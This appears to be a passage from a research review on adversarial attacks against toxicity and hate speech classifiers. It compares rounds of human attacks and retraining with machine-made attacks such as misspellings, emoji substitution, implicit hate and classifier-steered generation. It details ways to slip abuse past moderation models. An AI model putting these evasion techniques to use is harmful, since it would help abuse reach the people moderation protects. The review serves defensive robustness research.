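In these experiments, attack success immediately after one retraining ranged from 6% for ToxicTrap on tweets to 72% on Jigsaw comments. None of them followed a toxicity classifier through a second automatic cycle or measured how success against a retrained classifier grows with the number of queries, so they don't show how quickly success recovers. It's also unknown whether repeated retraining would push success towards zero, leave it at some stable level, or keep replacing old weaknesses with new ones. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* adds that white-box attacks remain a threat to hate speech detectors even as newer models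 come into use. Evidence from several rounds comes instead from human attackers, who wrote three rounds of 1,000 messages for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019).

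## Human attackers facing each retrained model

Human attackers aren't limited to a fixed set of alterations, as automatic recipes are, so they can respond to each retrained model with tricks that its training data lack. However, their success depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. When people fool the third model less often than the first, the third model may be stronger, but the attackers may also be tired, short of ideas or restricted by the rules of the task.

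### Three rounds with crowdworkers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues began with a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. The team collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, then repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. In another round, workers attacked the third retrained model by writing replies to an existing conversation instead of isolated messages.

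| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Replies in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages that passed every model in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Messages that passed the original model | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |

The first two rows disagree about how much the dialogue helped the attackers. By score, they regained less than half of what they had lost since round 1. By the share of messages that passed, they did slightly better than in round 1. If a share $p$ of messages passes and the two tries are independent, the expected score is

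$$5\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)$$

This gives 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66 for the first three rounds, close to the actual scores, but 4.73 for the dialogue round. A score of 2.89 would fit a pass rate of about 35%. One of the two dialogue figures may be wrong, or the team may have counted messages differently in that round. By either figure, replies got through more easily than isolated messages, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

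### Stronger models or tired attackers

The last row of the table helps explain the fall in scores because the original classifier never changed. It caught fewer messages as the rounds went on, whereas it would presumably have caught more if the workers had tired and written cruder ones. Among the messages it missed, the retrained model caught 59% in round 2 and 78% in round 3. Most of the fall in scores therefore came from the retraining. The workers may still have run short of new ideas, since old tricks would continue to fool the original classifier.

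Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a cleaner version of this comparison over 20 rounds. The model's task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, so the result is only indirect evidence about toxicity. One group of crowdworkers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, and another attacked a fixed model. The attackers' success rate stayed roughly constant against the fixed model but fell against the retrained one. Since both groups had the same task and the same bonus for fooling the model, fatigue can't explain the difference.

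The experiment used only ten paragraphs, which let the model improve unusually quickly. Even so, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model, ordinary training data did best for the first four rounds, and adversarial data did better only later. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The studies of toxicity classifiers stopped after three or four rounds of any one kind of attack, so they may have missed some of the long-term benefit.

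The dialogue round shows a limit that more rounds of isolated messages could not have removed. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot tell whether "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless or a cruel answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. When Dinan and colleagues retrained BERT on 3,000 offensive replies, its F1 was 66.4 with the preceding conversation and 59.0 without it. The model could evidently recognise many of the replies from their wording alone, so some of the attackers' success probably came from new kinds of wording as well as the missing context.

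### What the first round teaches about the third

The results of the live attacks depend on both the model's strength and the attackers' skill. Testing every model on the messages from every round is less realistic but easier to interpret. The table gives the share of offensive test messages that each model caught. The last row shows results for a comparison model that Dinan and colleagues trained on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had not tried to fool a classifier.

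| Added training messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | False alarms on friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (by design) | 0% (by design) | 0% (by design) | 1.4% |
| Round 1 | 70% | 0% (by design) | 22% | 2.3% |
| Rounds 1–2 | 81% | 57% | 0% (by design) | 2.2% |
| Rounds 1–3 | 86% | 59% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 58% | 20% | 8% | 1.0% |

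The team kept only messages that had fooled both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. Those two models necessarily score zero on these messages, so the zeros don't measure how well a model generalises.

A model trained on round 1 caught 22% of the round 3 attacks, with an F1 of 32.1. This is far below the 70% it caught in round 1 but well above the 8% caught by the model trained on three times as many ordinary messages. Each round had only 100 offensive test messages, so the true figure could plausibly be between 15% and 31%. The test is also unusually hard because it includes only attacks that had already fooled a model trained on rounds 1 and 2. The round 1 model might have caught many of the round 3 messages that this stronger model stopped. Some of the 22% may also be due to chance, since two separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes.

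Later attacks were closer to the implicit attacks in the first section than to typos or leetspeak. Only 1.2% of the round 3 messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages. The word "not" appeared in 9.8% of the round 3 messages and 2.8% of the ordinary ones. Workers also used figures of speech and insults that depend on general knowledge.

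Retraining increased false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4% over the three rounds, while recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. About one comment in ten is offensive, so the share of acceptable comments the model flagged rose from roughly 1.5% to 3.5%. False alarms on the friendly chat messages doubled but stayed low. Those messages are an easy test because they come from strangers discussing their hobbies. The attackers wrote no harmless messages with negation or figures of speech, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned to interpret such language correctly or just to flag it.

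### Four rounds with trained annotators

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write hateful text that they hoped the classifier would pass and harmless text that they hoped it would flag. The first model was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 more entries. The team kept the unsuccessful attempts too, so a model doesn't automatically score zero on the entries written to fool it.

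The annotators' instructions changed each round. In round 1 they followed their own ideas. In round 2 they received a list of known tricks, such as asking rhetorical questions, putting spaces between letters and quoting hate speech in order to oppose it. In round 3 they took inspiration from real hateful content online, and in round 4 each annotator focused on one target of hate. From round 2 on, half of the entries were contrast examples, made by changing an existing entry slightly so that its label flips. For instance, replacing an ethnic group with "the local council" can turn hate speech into an ordinary complaint.

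| Round | All entries that fooled the model | Hateful entries it missed | Harmless entries it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The last two columns above follow the table in Vidgen and colleagues' paper, which is correct. Vidgen and colleagues swap these columns when they discuss rounds 1 and 4 in their text. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, so the table's rates give the overall rate of 54.7%, while the swapped rates would give 59.1%.

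After round 2, the overall error rate kept falling only because the model flagged fewer harmless entries. Annotators got hateful text past it slightly more often in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2, partly because they wrote more implicit hate, which is harder to detect. If round 4 had contained the same mix of types as round 2, the miss rate would have been about 29%, almost the same as in round 2.

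Two other changes make the live rates hard to compare. Annotators didn't see the model's prediction while writing contrast examples, so half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 came from a less adaptive attack than those in round 1. This probably exaggerates the first drop. But the annotators also gained experience and drew on real hate forums, so their success rate could have stayed constant even if the model had improved.

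### Which rounds carry over

Fixed test sets from each round avoid these problems. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
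| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 alone | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

A model trained on round 1 alone scored 92.2 on held-out examples from round 1 and 47.7 on round 3, which is no better than guessing. Adding round 1 data to the public datasets also did not help against the attacks of rounds 3 and 4. Someone who tested only on held-out examples from round 1 would have concluded that retraining had nearly solved the problem.

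Training on round 2 generalized much better. A model trained on that round alone scored about as well on the two later rounds as on round 2 itself, and better on round 4 than a model trained on round 4 (69.6). The list of tricks may have made the data more varied, and the contrast examples probably made the model rely less on single words. But rounds 3 and 4 also contained contrast examples, so the round 2 training data already included the general format of those tests. It did not include text inspired by real hate forums, which the model still classified fairly well.

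Robustness also depended on who wrote the text. Vidgen and colleagues found that a model did well on round 2 entries from the same annotators as its training data, but substantially worse when they held out some annotators. They then built every test set so that about half of the entries came from annotators absent from the training data. On round 2, the model trained on rounds 1 to 3 scored 85.3 on the development set, which came entirely from familiar annotators, and 78.0 on the test set. Its score on the new annotators' entries alone was therefore probably near 71.

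Annotators in round 2 often reused sentence templates, changing only the name of the group, and the team banned this after the round. By round 4 the two scores were almost equal (76.4 and 76.0). The earlier gap therefore probably came more from the model having learned individual annotators' habits than from any general difficulty with annotators whose writing it had not seen.

### A fixed suite of hate speech tests

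The team also used *HateCheck*, whose test cases were not written to fool these particular models. Its 29 tests came from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who work for non-governmental organisations. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as a threat or an insult with a misspelled slur. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which provides versions for ten languages, explains that these contrasts share words with hateful text but are clearly not hateful.

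Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the one trained on rounds 1 to 3. The final model classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones correctly, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more text. After one round, the model classified 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, and it flagged more harmless cases than the first model had. About two thirds of the round 1 entries were hateful, which may have made it flag too much. Perspective API classified 90% of the hateful cases but only 48% of the harmless ones correctly.

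Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be fully independent of their training data. The tricks they gave annotators in round 2 exploit many of the weaknesses HateCheck tests, including misspellings, harmless profanity and replies that condemn hate. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck cases. That is a tiny share of the data, but similar sentences matter more than identical ones, and the final model's training data repeated the round 2 entries a hundred times. Two of the researchers also helped write HateCheck. The 95% result is therefore good evidence that the model had learned to handle these known problems, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

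### Emoji as a held-out family

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked ten annotators to fool a model with messages that contained emoji. The model had been trained on the public datasets and all four rounds of text attacks, and it scored 95.6% on HateCheck. Its training data had few emoji, so this is close to a test of an attack type absent from training. The annotators fooled it with more than 60% of their messages, a rate 35 percentage points higher than in the last text round and also higher than in the first.

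This jump shows that the model had not become robust in general, despite attackers' low success rate in the last text round. It also suggests that fatigue doesn't fully explain the earlier fall, because people could still fool the model once they could use emoji. Fatigue may still have played a part, since a new project can bring fresh energy along with new tools. Results on a fixed test don't depend on attackers' energy, and Kirk and colleagues wrote one called HatemojiCheck, with 3,930 short statements. Before any emoji training, the model classified 71.7% of the original emoji statements correctly, compared with 93.4% of the versions without emoji.

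The results varied greatly with what the emoji replaced:

- When an emoji replaced letters inside a slur, the model classified 85% of the statements correctly. This is similar to the disguised spellings in its training data.
- When an emoji replaced the name of the group under attack, it classified 33% correctly.
- When emoji replaced two parts of the statement, such as the group and the threatening verb, it classified 3% correctly.

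The model also did well when an emoji replaced only the verb, but it seems to have reacted mainly to the name of the group and ignored the emoji. When the emoji was friendly, as in a statement of love for a group, the model still flagged 58% of the statements. Without the friendly versions, the model would have seemed to resist an unseen attack.

Kirk and colleagues then ran three rounds of emoji attacks and retraining, with a contrast example for each entry:

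| | Before emoji training | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on text attacks | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| F1 on emoji attacks | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| HatemojiCheck: hateful cases caught | 77.0% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| HatemojiCheck: harmless cases flagged | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 18.0% |

The first round, with about 2,000 entries, brought almost all of the improvement. The rate at which annotators fooled the model fell by 24 percentage points after that round and by only 1 point after the next. The model's performance on text dropped very little. False alarms on the fixed test fell slightly overall, but after one round the model still flagged 55% of neutral statements such as "My new manager is [name of a group]."

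The small second drop reflects a change in the annotators' tactics rather than new emoji tricks. At first they mostly replaced group names and letters with emoji. Once retraining had taught the model to handle these substitutions fairly well, they turned to irony, satire and mockery. Implicit abuse rose from 7% of the hateful entries in the first emoji round to 28% in the third. It had fooled the models 46.4% of the time in the text rounds, compared with 18.2% for threats, and four rounds of text had not removed this weakness.

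Kirk and colleagues did not test the same model without the four text rounds, so their results can't show how much those rounds helped against emoji. The model trained on those rounds beat Perspective API's identity attack score on HatemojiCheck, 77.9% to 68.9%, but the two systems differ in many ways besides the text rounds.

Moderators that run on chat models may also let an attacker argue with the verdict. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests replies that push a moderator to relabel hate as harmless, or the reverse. Linguists and the language model GPT-5.1 helped write the replies. The study compares accuracy before and after the replies but does not retrain the moderators over several rounds. The repeated human attacks on toxicity classifiers mostly involved much smaller models, with at most about 335 million parameters, and it's unclear how closely a large chat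 model would follow the same pattern.

### Helping attackers who run out of ideas

Kirk and colleagues note that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing unrealistic or easy examples. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes a German project that tried to prevent this by changing the method in every round. The researchers first let annotators write freely, then gave them translations of the English attacks by Vidgen's team, then newspaper sentences that the model had flagged, and finally asked them for contrast examples.

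People who typed their own attacks fooled the model 41.3% of the time in round 1, 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4. The last two figures come from only 138 and 160 entries, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In round 4, contrast examples fooled the model 37.8% of the time, somewhat more often than freely written attacks did. This suggests that some of the apparent robustness depends on how researchers ask people to attack.

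In the newspaper round, the model, by then retrained twice, flagged 8,056 of one million news sentences. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with those the model was most confident about, and only 48 were hate speech. On a site with very little hate speech, even a model that wrongly flags fewer than 1% of sentences could be wrong about most of what it flags.

Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 percentage points on the project's own test set and on the German version of HateCheck, but lowered it slightly on ordinary web data. Adding data from a single round could sharply reduce accuracy on some kinds of abuse. When Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 entries from the newspaper round, almost all of them harmless, accuracy on implicit insults fell by 31 points from 74.5%. When they added 800 entries from round 4, accuracy on direct threats fell by 38 points from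 93.6%. Adding a mixture of 800 entries from all four rounds lowered accuracy on threats by only 7 points and slightly improved it on implicit insults. Retraining only on the most recent attacks therefore seems risky even when people wrote them, much as it was with Kang's sequence of automatic alterations.

### How long people need to beat a retrained model

Success rates depend on how long people keep trying, so the time they need is a useful second measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured it for a related task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Their classifier is given a short piece of fiction and detects whether the next sentence introduces an injury. Contractors had to write or edit passages so that they still contained an injury a reader would recognise but the classifier would miss.

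The researchers retrained the classifier on three kinds of attack: passages that contractors wrote unaided, automatic paraphrases of those passages, and rewrites made with a tool. The tool highlights the words that most influence the score and suggests replacements that lower it. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three kinds of training |
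|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases. In the main experiment with the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier for each day without saying which one, so tiredness would have slowed contractors equally against all of them. Every classifier also had the same number of training passages, so the gain didn't come from extra data.

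A shift towards flagging more text doesn't explain the result either, because the false alarm rate on ordinary passages was 25.5% before retraining and 24.5% afterwards. The rate was high because the researchers had chosen a very strict threshold. A website that hid a quarter of its harmless comments would be unusable, but their classifier filtered a story generator, which could try another sentence.

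Robustness transferred partly between attack methods. Training on unaided attacks and paraphrases, without any tool-assisted examples, made tool-assisted attacks slower. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that people had designed against earlier versions. However, the tool cancelled out most of the benefit of retraining. Attackers with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, not much more than the 20 minutes that attackers without it needed against the original.

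These averages describe the contractors, whose successful attacks became milder as the classifier improved. Many of the later ones only implied an injury, for example by having a character meet a dead relative in the afterlife. A researcher on the team used the same tool differently and, after about an hour, got the classifier to accept a sentence that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with a rambling list of military suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on who attacks. For a moderation system, a few determined attackers may matter more than the average one, since a person who finds a reliable trick can share it.

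*Dynabench* (2021), which describes the platform behind the German and emoji projects, points out that the cost of measuring robustness this way is likely to rise with each round because fewer attempts fool the model. If a successful attack takes 26 minutes on average, 1,000 of them take more than 430 hours, not counting the time needed to check the labels.

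## Training on human-written attacks and testing on machine-made ones, and the reverse

Human attacks are slow to collect. Even with a tool to help them, Ziegler's contractors needed 26 minutes for each successful attack on the final classifier. A program that misspells words took 0.15 seconds per altered text in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022). If training on machine-made attacks also protected a classifier against people, developers could skip most of the human work. The reverse matters too, because someone may use a downloaded attack program against a classifier trained on human-written attacks.

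### What people write and what programs write

Most attack programs alter an existing toxic text, and those that disguise insulting words can do little to a text that has none. People can write something new. By the third round of Dinan's experiment, the crowdworkers had mostly dropped obscenities and were using more negation and figures of speech. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) found in *ToxiGen* that 83.3% of the texts Vidgen's annotators wrote contain no word from a profanity list, compared with 30.2% of the Davidson tweets.

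But people also misspell words, and language models can write implicit hate, so the author of an attack and the type of attack are separate matters:

| | Altered spelling or words | New sentences with implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| People | Misspellings in online comments | Attacks from Dinan's and Vidgen's experiments |
| Programs | TextBugger, TextFooler, ToxicTrap | Statements in ToxiGen |

Training a classifier on human-written sentences and testing it on machine-generated typos changes both who wrote the attacks and what type they are. If the classifier fails, the new attack type alone may be the cause.

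### Collecting human misspellings

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched 18.3 million texts from sources including Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites for the ways people really misspell words. Their program gives each word a code based on its sound. It keeps the first letters, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, giving similar sounds the same digit. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630. The program treats look-alikes such as "@" and "a" as the same character. To find misspellings of a word, it looks up everything with the same code and discards spellings that differ by more than a set number of characters. This produced over 600,000 spellings.

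Some human-written misspellings add a meaning, such as "democRATs". Others have hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeated letters ("diiirty") or a different letter for the same sound ("republikan"). TextBugger, one of the five recipes that Bespalov and colleagues used for training, instead turns "garbage" into "gabrage" and "dumb" into "dub".

To see how realistic the machine-made spellings were, Le and colleagues listed every misspelling of certain offensive words that each program could make. They then checked which ones at least 50 Reddit users had written, and which occurred in 34 million news comments.

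| Source of misspellings | Found on Reddit (five obscenities) | Found in news comments (over 3,000 offensive words) |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents to letters) | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| Collected human spellings | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The last row is high partly because the collection itself drew on Reddit and news sites. The low figures for the programs are more informative. Almost nobody writes text like DeepWordBug's output, though it's one of the standard programs for testing robustness to typos.

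*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) presents a dataset of misspellings that people wrote and checked, and reports that these have different characteristics from algorithm-made ones. The dataset would make a good test set for classifiers trained on algorithm-made misspellings.

### Training on human spellings

Le and colleagues then used their collection to build an attack program. The program finds the word that most affects the classifier's output, tries the human spellings of it, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. People wrote the spellings, but the program places them, so the attack is only partly human. A stronger version can choose between human spellings and TextBugger's alterations for each word.

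*Perturbations in the Wild* tests three defenses for BERT. The first cleans the text before classification by removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and correcting the spelling. The second is adversarial training on spellings that people used in a separate set of 34 million news comments. The third replaces BERT with a small network whose only input is the words' sound codes. The table averages the paper's attack success rates across Wikipedia comments, Davidson tweets and a cyberbullying dataset.

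| Classifier | Human spellings | Human spellings and TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75% | 89% |
| BERT with text cleaning | 63% | 83% |
| BERT trained on human spellings | 35% | 70% |
| Network that sees only sounds | 10% | 87% |

Adversarial training more than halved the success rate of attacks that used human-written spellings, but attacks that could also use TextBugger still succeeded 70% of the time. If both attacks were tested on similar texts, at least half of those successes were on texts where human-written spellings alone had failed, so they needed machine-made alterations.

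The overlap figures above suggest why. The defenders took their training spellings from what appears to be the same set of news comments, which contained 55.7% of the attacker's human spellings of offensive words and 7.1% of TextBugger's. The first column of results therefore covers many spellings that could also have been in the training data, while the second adds many new ones. The results are what the memorisation hypothesis predicts, but they don't rule out some more general learning, since the combined attack also became less successful.

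The sound-based network had no altered texts in its training data but still resisted human spellings better than the retrained BERT, because people usually preserve the sound of a word so that others can read it. It had an advantage in this test, however, because the attack found its spellings with the same sound codes that the network takes as input. TextBugger often changes the sound, and against it the network was almost as vulnerable as ordinary BERT.

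Le and colleagues didn't run TextBugger by itself against the retrained classifier, which would have directly tested whether training on human-written attacks protects against a machine-made one. They also don't report false alarm rates for the defended classifiers, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more text. The main experiment allowed only spellings one character away from the original, which excludes spellings real users could write, such as "dirrrty" and "de-pres-sion".

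In a smaller test, Le and colleagues replaced random words in 200 toxic Wikipedia comments with human-written misspellings. Perspective API's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of each comment was misspelled and to 0.82 when half was, while the retrained BERT's score stayed fairly constant. They call this score precision, but since every comment was toxic, it is presumably the share that the classifier caught. Under the combined attack, which searches for the most damaging spellings, Perspective's score fell to 0.12.

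### Correcting human spelling with machine-made training data

Kurita's team cited a translation experiment in which training on artificial noise did not help against natural errors. The closest equivalent for toxicity in *Perturbations in the Wild* is its test of NeuSpell, a spelling corrector trained on common misspellings and on synthetic ones made by shuffling characters. Adding NeuSpell lowered the success rate of TextBugger's machine-made attacks by 14.7 percentage points, averaged over all the classifiers and datasets, but lowered that of human misspellings by only 7.5. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of human misspellings, which don't follow fixed rules.

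Separating the two classifiers gives a different picture. The rates below are averages over the three datasets, before and after adding the corrector.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 81% → 69% | 81% → 64% |
| Human spellings | 75% → 63% | 87% → 84% |

The corrector worked equally well against both attacks on BERT, so the whole difference comes from RoBERTa. The version of BERT tested ignores capital letters and RoBERTa doesn't. A likely explanation is that the corrector can't undo spellings like "democRATs", which changes only the capitalization. If so, the synthetic training data lacked one human habit, and developers could fix this by converting all text to lower case. That would be a much smaller problem than an inability to learn human spelling from machine-made examples.

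Automatically replacing look-alike characters also stops some machine-made attacks almost completely. It cut DeepWordBug's success rate against BERT from 58% to 4%, but human-written spellings succeeded about 75% of the time with or without it. A developer who tested only with DeepWordBug could therefore conclude that a short list of character replacements had solved the problem.

### Training on letter changes and testing on synonyms

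Dyrmishi's team asked whether hardening a classifier with fast, unrealistic attacks also protects it against realistic ones. In their text experiment, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, and the realistic ones were the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS, which take about four to five times as long per text. Each attack supplied the same number of training examples.

Training on letter changes gave only limited protection against synonym swaps, and generating more altered texts didn't help. Unlike the ToxicTrap experiment, this one tests a family of attacks that was left out of training.

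To find out why anything carried over, Dyrmishi and colleagues looked at the vector that the classifier computes for each sentence in its last hidden layer. They measured whether the two kinds of attack move this vector in the same direction, and how far each one moves it:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two vectors, $x$ is the original text, $\hat{x}$ is the altered text, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest ordinary text that the classifier correctly puts in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the altered text is as far from the original as $x^{nn}$ is. Letter changes and synonyms moved sentences in similar directions and by similar amounts. This gives some support to the suggestion by Bespalov's team that different attack families exploit a shared weakness. It also shows that a shared direction isn't enough for full protection.

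"Realistic" here means that the altered sentence still reads as a plausible sentence with the same meaning, and both of the realistic attacks are programs. For abusive text, the labels are almost backwards. People do misspell insults to get past moderators, though not in the way DeepWordBug does, whereas a synonym attack may turn "idiots" into "geeks" and leave nothing to moderate. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about transfer between two families of machine attacks, but little evidence about human attackers.

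### Training on machine-written hate

ToxiGen comes closer to what human attackers write. Hartvigsen's team wanted hateful statements without slurs or swearwords, and harmless statements about the same groups. For each of 13 groups, they collected examples of both kinds and prompted GPT-3 with a selection of them to write more. For 14,174 of the resulting 274,186 statements, a toxicity classifier also steered GPT-3 as it wrote.

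A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and normally favours fragments that are likely to come next. The steering method, ALICE, adds the classifier's opinion of the text so far:

$$\text{score}(w_{i+1}) = \lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

The first probability is the language model's estimate that $w_{i+1}$ follows the text $w_{0:i}$. The second is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, which is "benign" if the examples were hateful and "toxic" if they were harmless. Both weights were 0.5, so the program in effect multiplies the two probabilities. Suppose the wrong label is "benign", and one continuation has a 40% probability under the language model and a 10% probability of being benign under the classifier, while another has 10% and 80%. The products are 0.04 and 0.08, so the program ranks the second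 higher. It uses a beam search over ten partial sentences.

The attacks targeted HateBERT, fine-tuned to detect offensive language. In a comparison with 125 prompts, 26.4% of the steered statements fooled it, against 16.8% of the unsteered ones. But steering also made the text milder. Of 62 steered statements written from hateful examples, annotators agreed that 25 were toxic, compared with 42 of the 62 unsteered ones. Training labels come from the prompt, not from annotators, so most of the steered statements labelled "toxic" are probably mislabelled. This "wolf" problem is much more common here than in the word-level attacks that Zhu and colleagues checked.

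Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on these statements and tested them on three human-written datasets. One was the set of attacks from Vidgen's experiment, so this directly tests machine-made training data against human attackers. The scores are AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test set | Classifier | No fine-tuning | Steered text | Unsteered text | Both |
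|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen's human attacks | HateBERT | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Tweets with implicit hate | HateBERT | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Social media posts | HateBERT | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ToxiGen statements checked by people | HateBERT | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
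| | RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Machine-written data helped only a little against human attacks. HateBERT went from chance to 0.66, so it still ranked a harmless text above a hateful one about a third of the time. RoBERTa barely improved. Both classifiers scored above 0.9 on new ToxiGen statements, so a developer who tested only on machine-written text would have greatly overestimated how well they handle human attacks. Annotators took 90.5% of the checked ToxiGen statements for human writing, so text can apparently look human to people and still prepare a classifier poorly for what human attackers write.

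Across the six results on human-written text, training on steered text gave exactly the same average score as training on an equal amount of unsteered text. On Vidgen's attacks, HateBERT did worse after training on text designed to fool it (0.54) than after training on ordinary generated text (0.59). The wrong labels may have offset any benefit from the harder examples. The better results in the last column may simply come from having twice as much data.

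Greater robustness accounts for only part of the improvement that did occur. HateBERT had been trained to detect offensive language, while the annotators in Vidgen's experiment labelled hate against groups and didn't count harmless profanity as hate. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen brought it closer to their definition. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments, because its list of hazards doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. A low score on another team's data may therefore result mostly from differing definitions rather than from the attacks.

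Training on machine-written sentences also leaves classifiers open to machine-made word changes, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga found when they attacked classifiers trained on ToxiGen.

### Whether programs can find new kinds of abuse

For machine-made training data to replace human attackers, programs must produce abuse that developers don't already have. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested this on comments from news sites, which annotators had sorted into identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit comments. For each category, they gave a program 25 toxic comments from outside it. The program had to turn these into toxic comments that fit the category but that Perspective API would not flag.

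They compared several methods. One replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Another, Polyjuice, uses GPT-2, a small language model, to negate, shorten, extend or rearrange the comment. In Discover-Adapt, which Lal and colleagues developed, the large language model PaLM 2 lists types of toxicity and then rewrites the comment to fit one of them. In one example, PaLM 2 turned a sneer about preferring Hitler into a remark about wanting women back in the kitchen.

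Each cell gives the percentage of generated comments that fooled Perspective, followed by the percentage that fooled it and belonged to the missing category.

| Missing category | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 6.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 3.5 |
| Insults | 16.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 3.6 |
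| Obscenity | 18.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 1.2 |
| Threats | 12.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 2.6 |

Synonym swaps rarely fooled Perspective. These methods try to preserve a comment's meaning so that its label stays correct, and a synonym for an insult is usually another insult that the classifier detects. Some swapped comments fell into the missing category, but almost none of those fooled Perspective. Rewrites by language models fooled it much more often, but mostly with new versions of the same kind of abuse. When identity attacks were the missing category, a method in which PaLM 2 explains why a comment is toxic before rewriting it had the highest success rate (57.2%) but produced no successful identity attacks.

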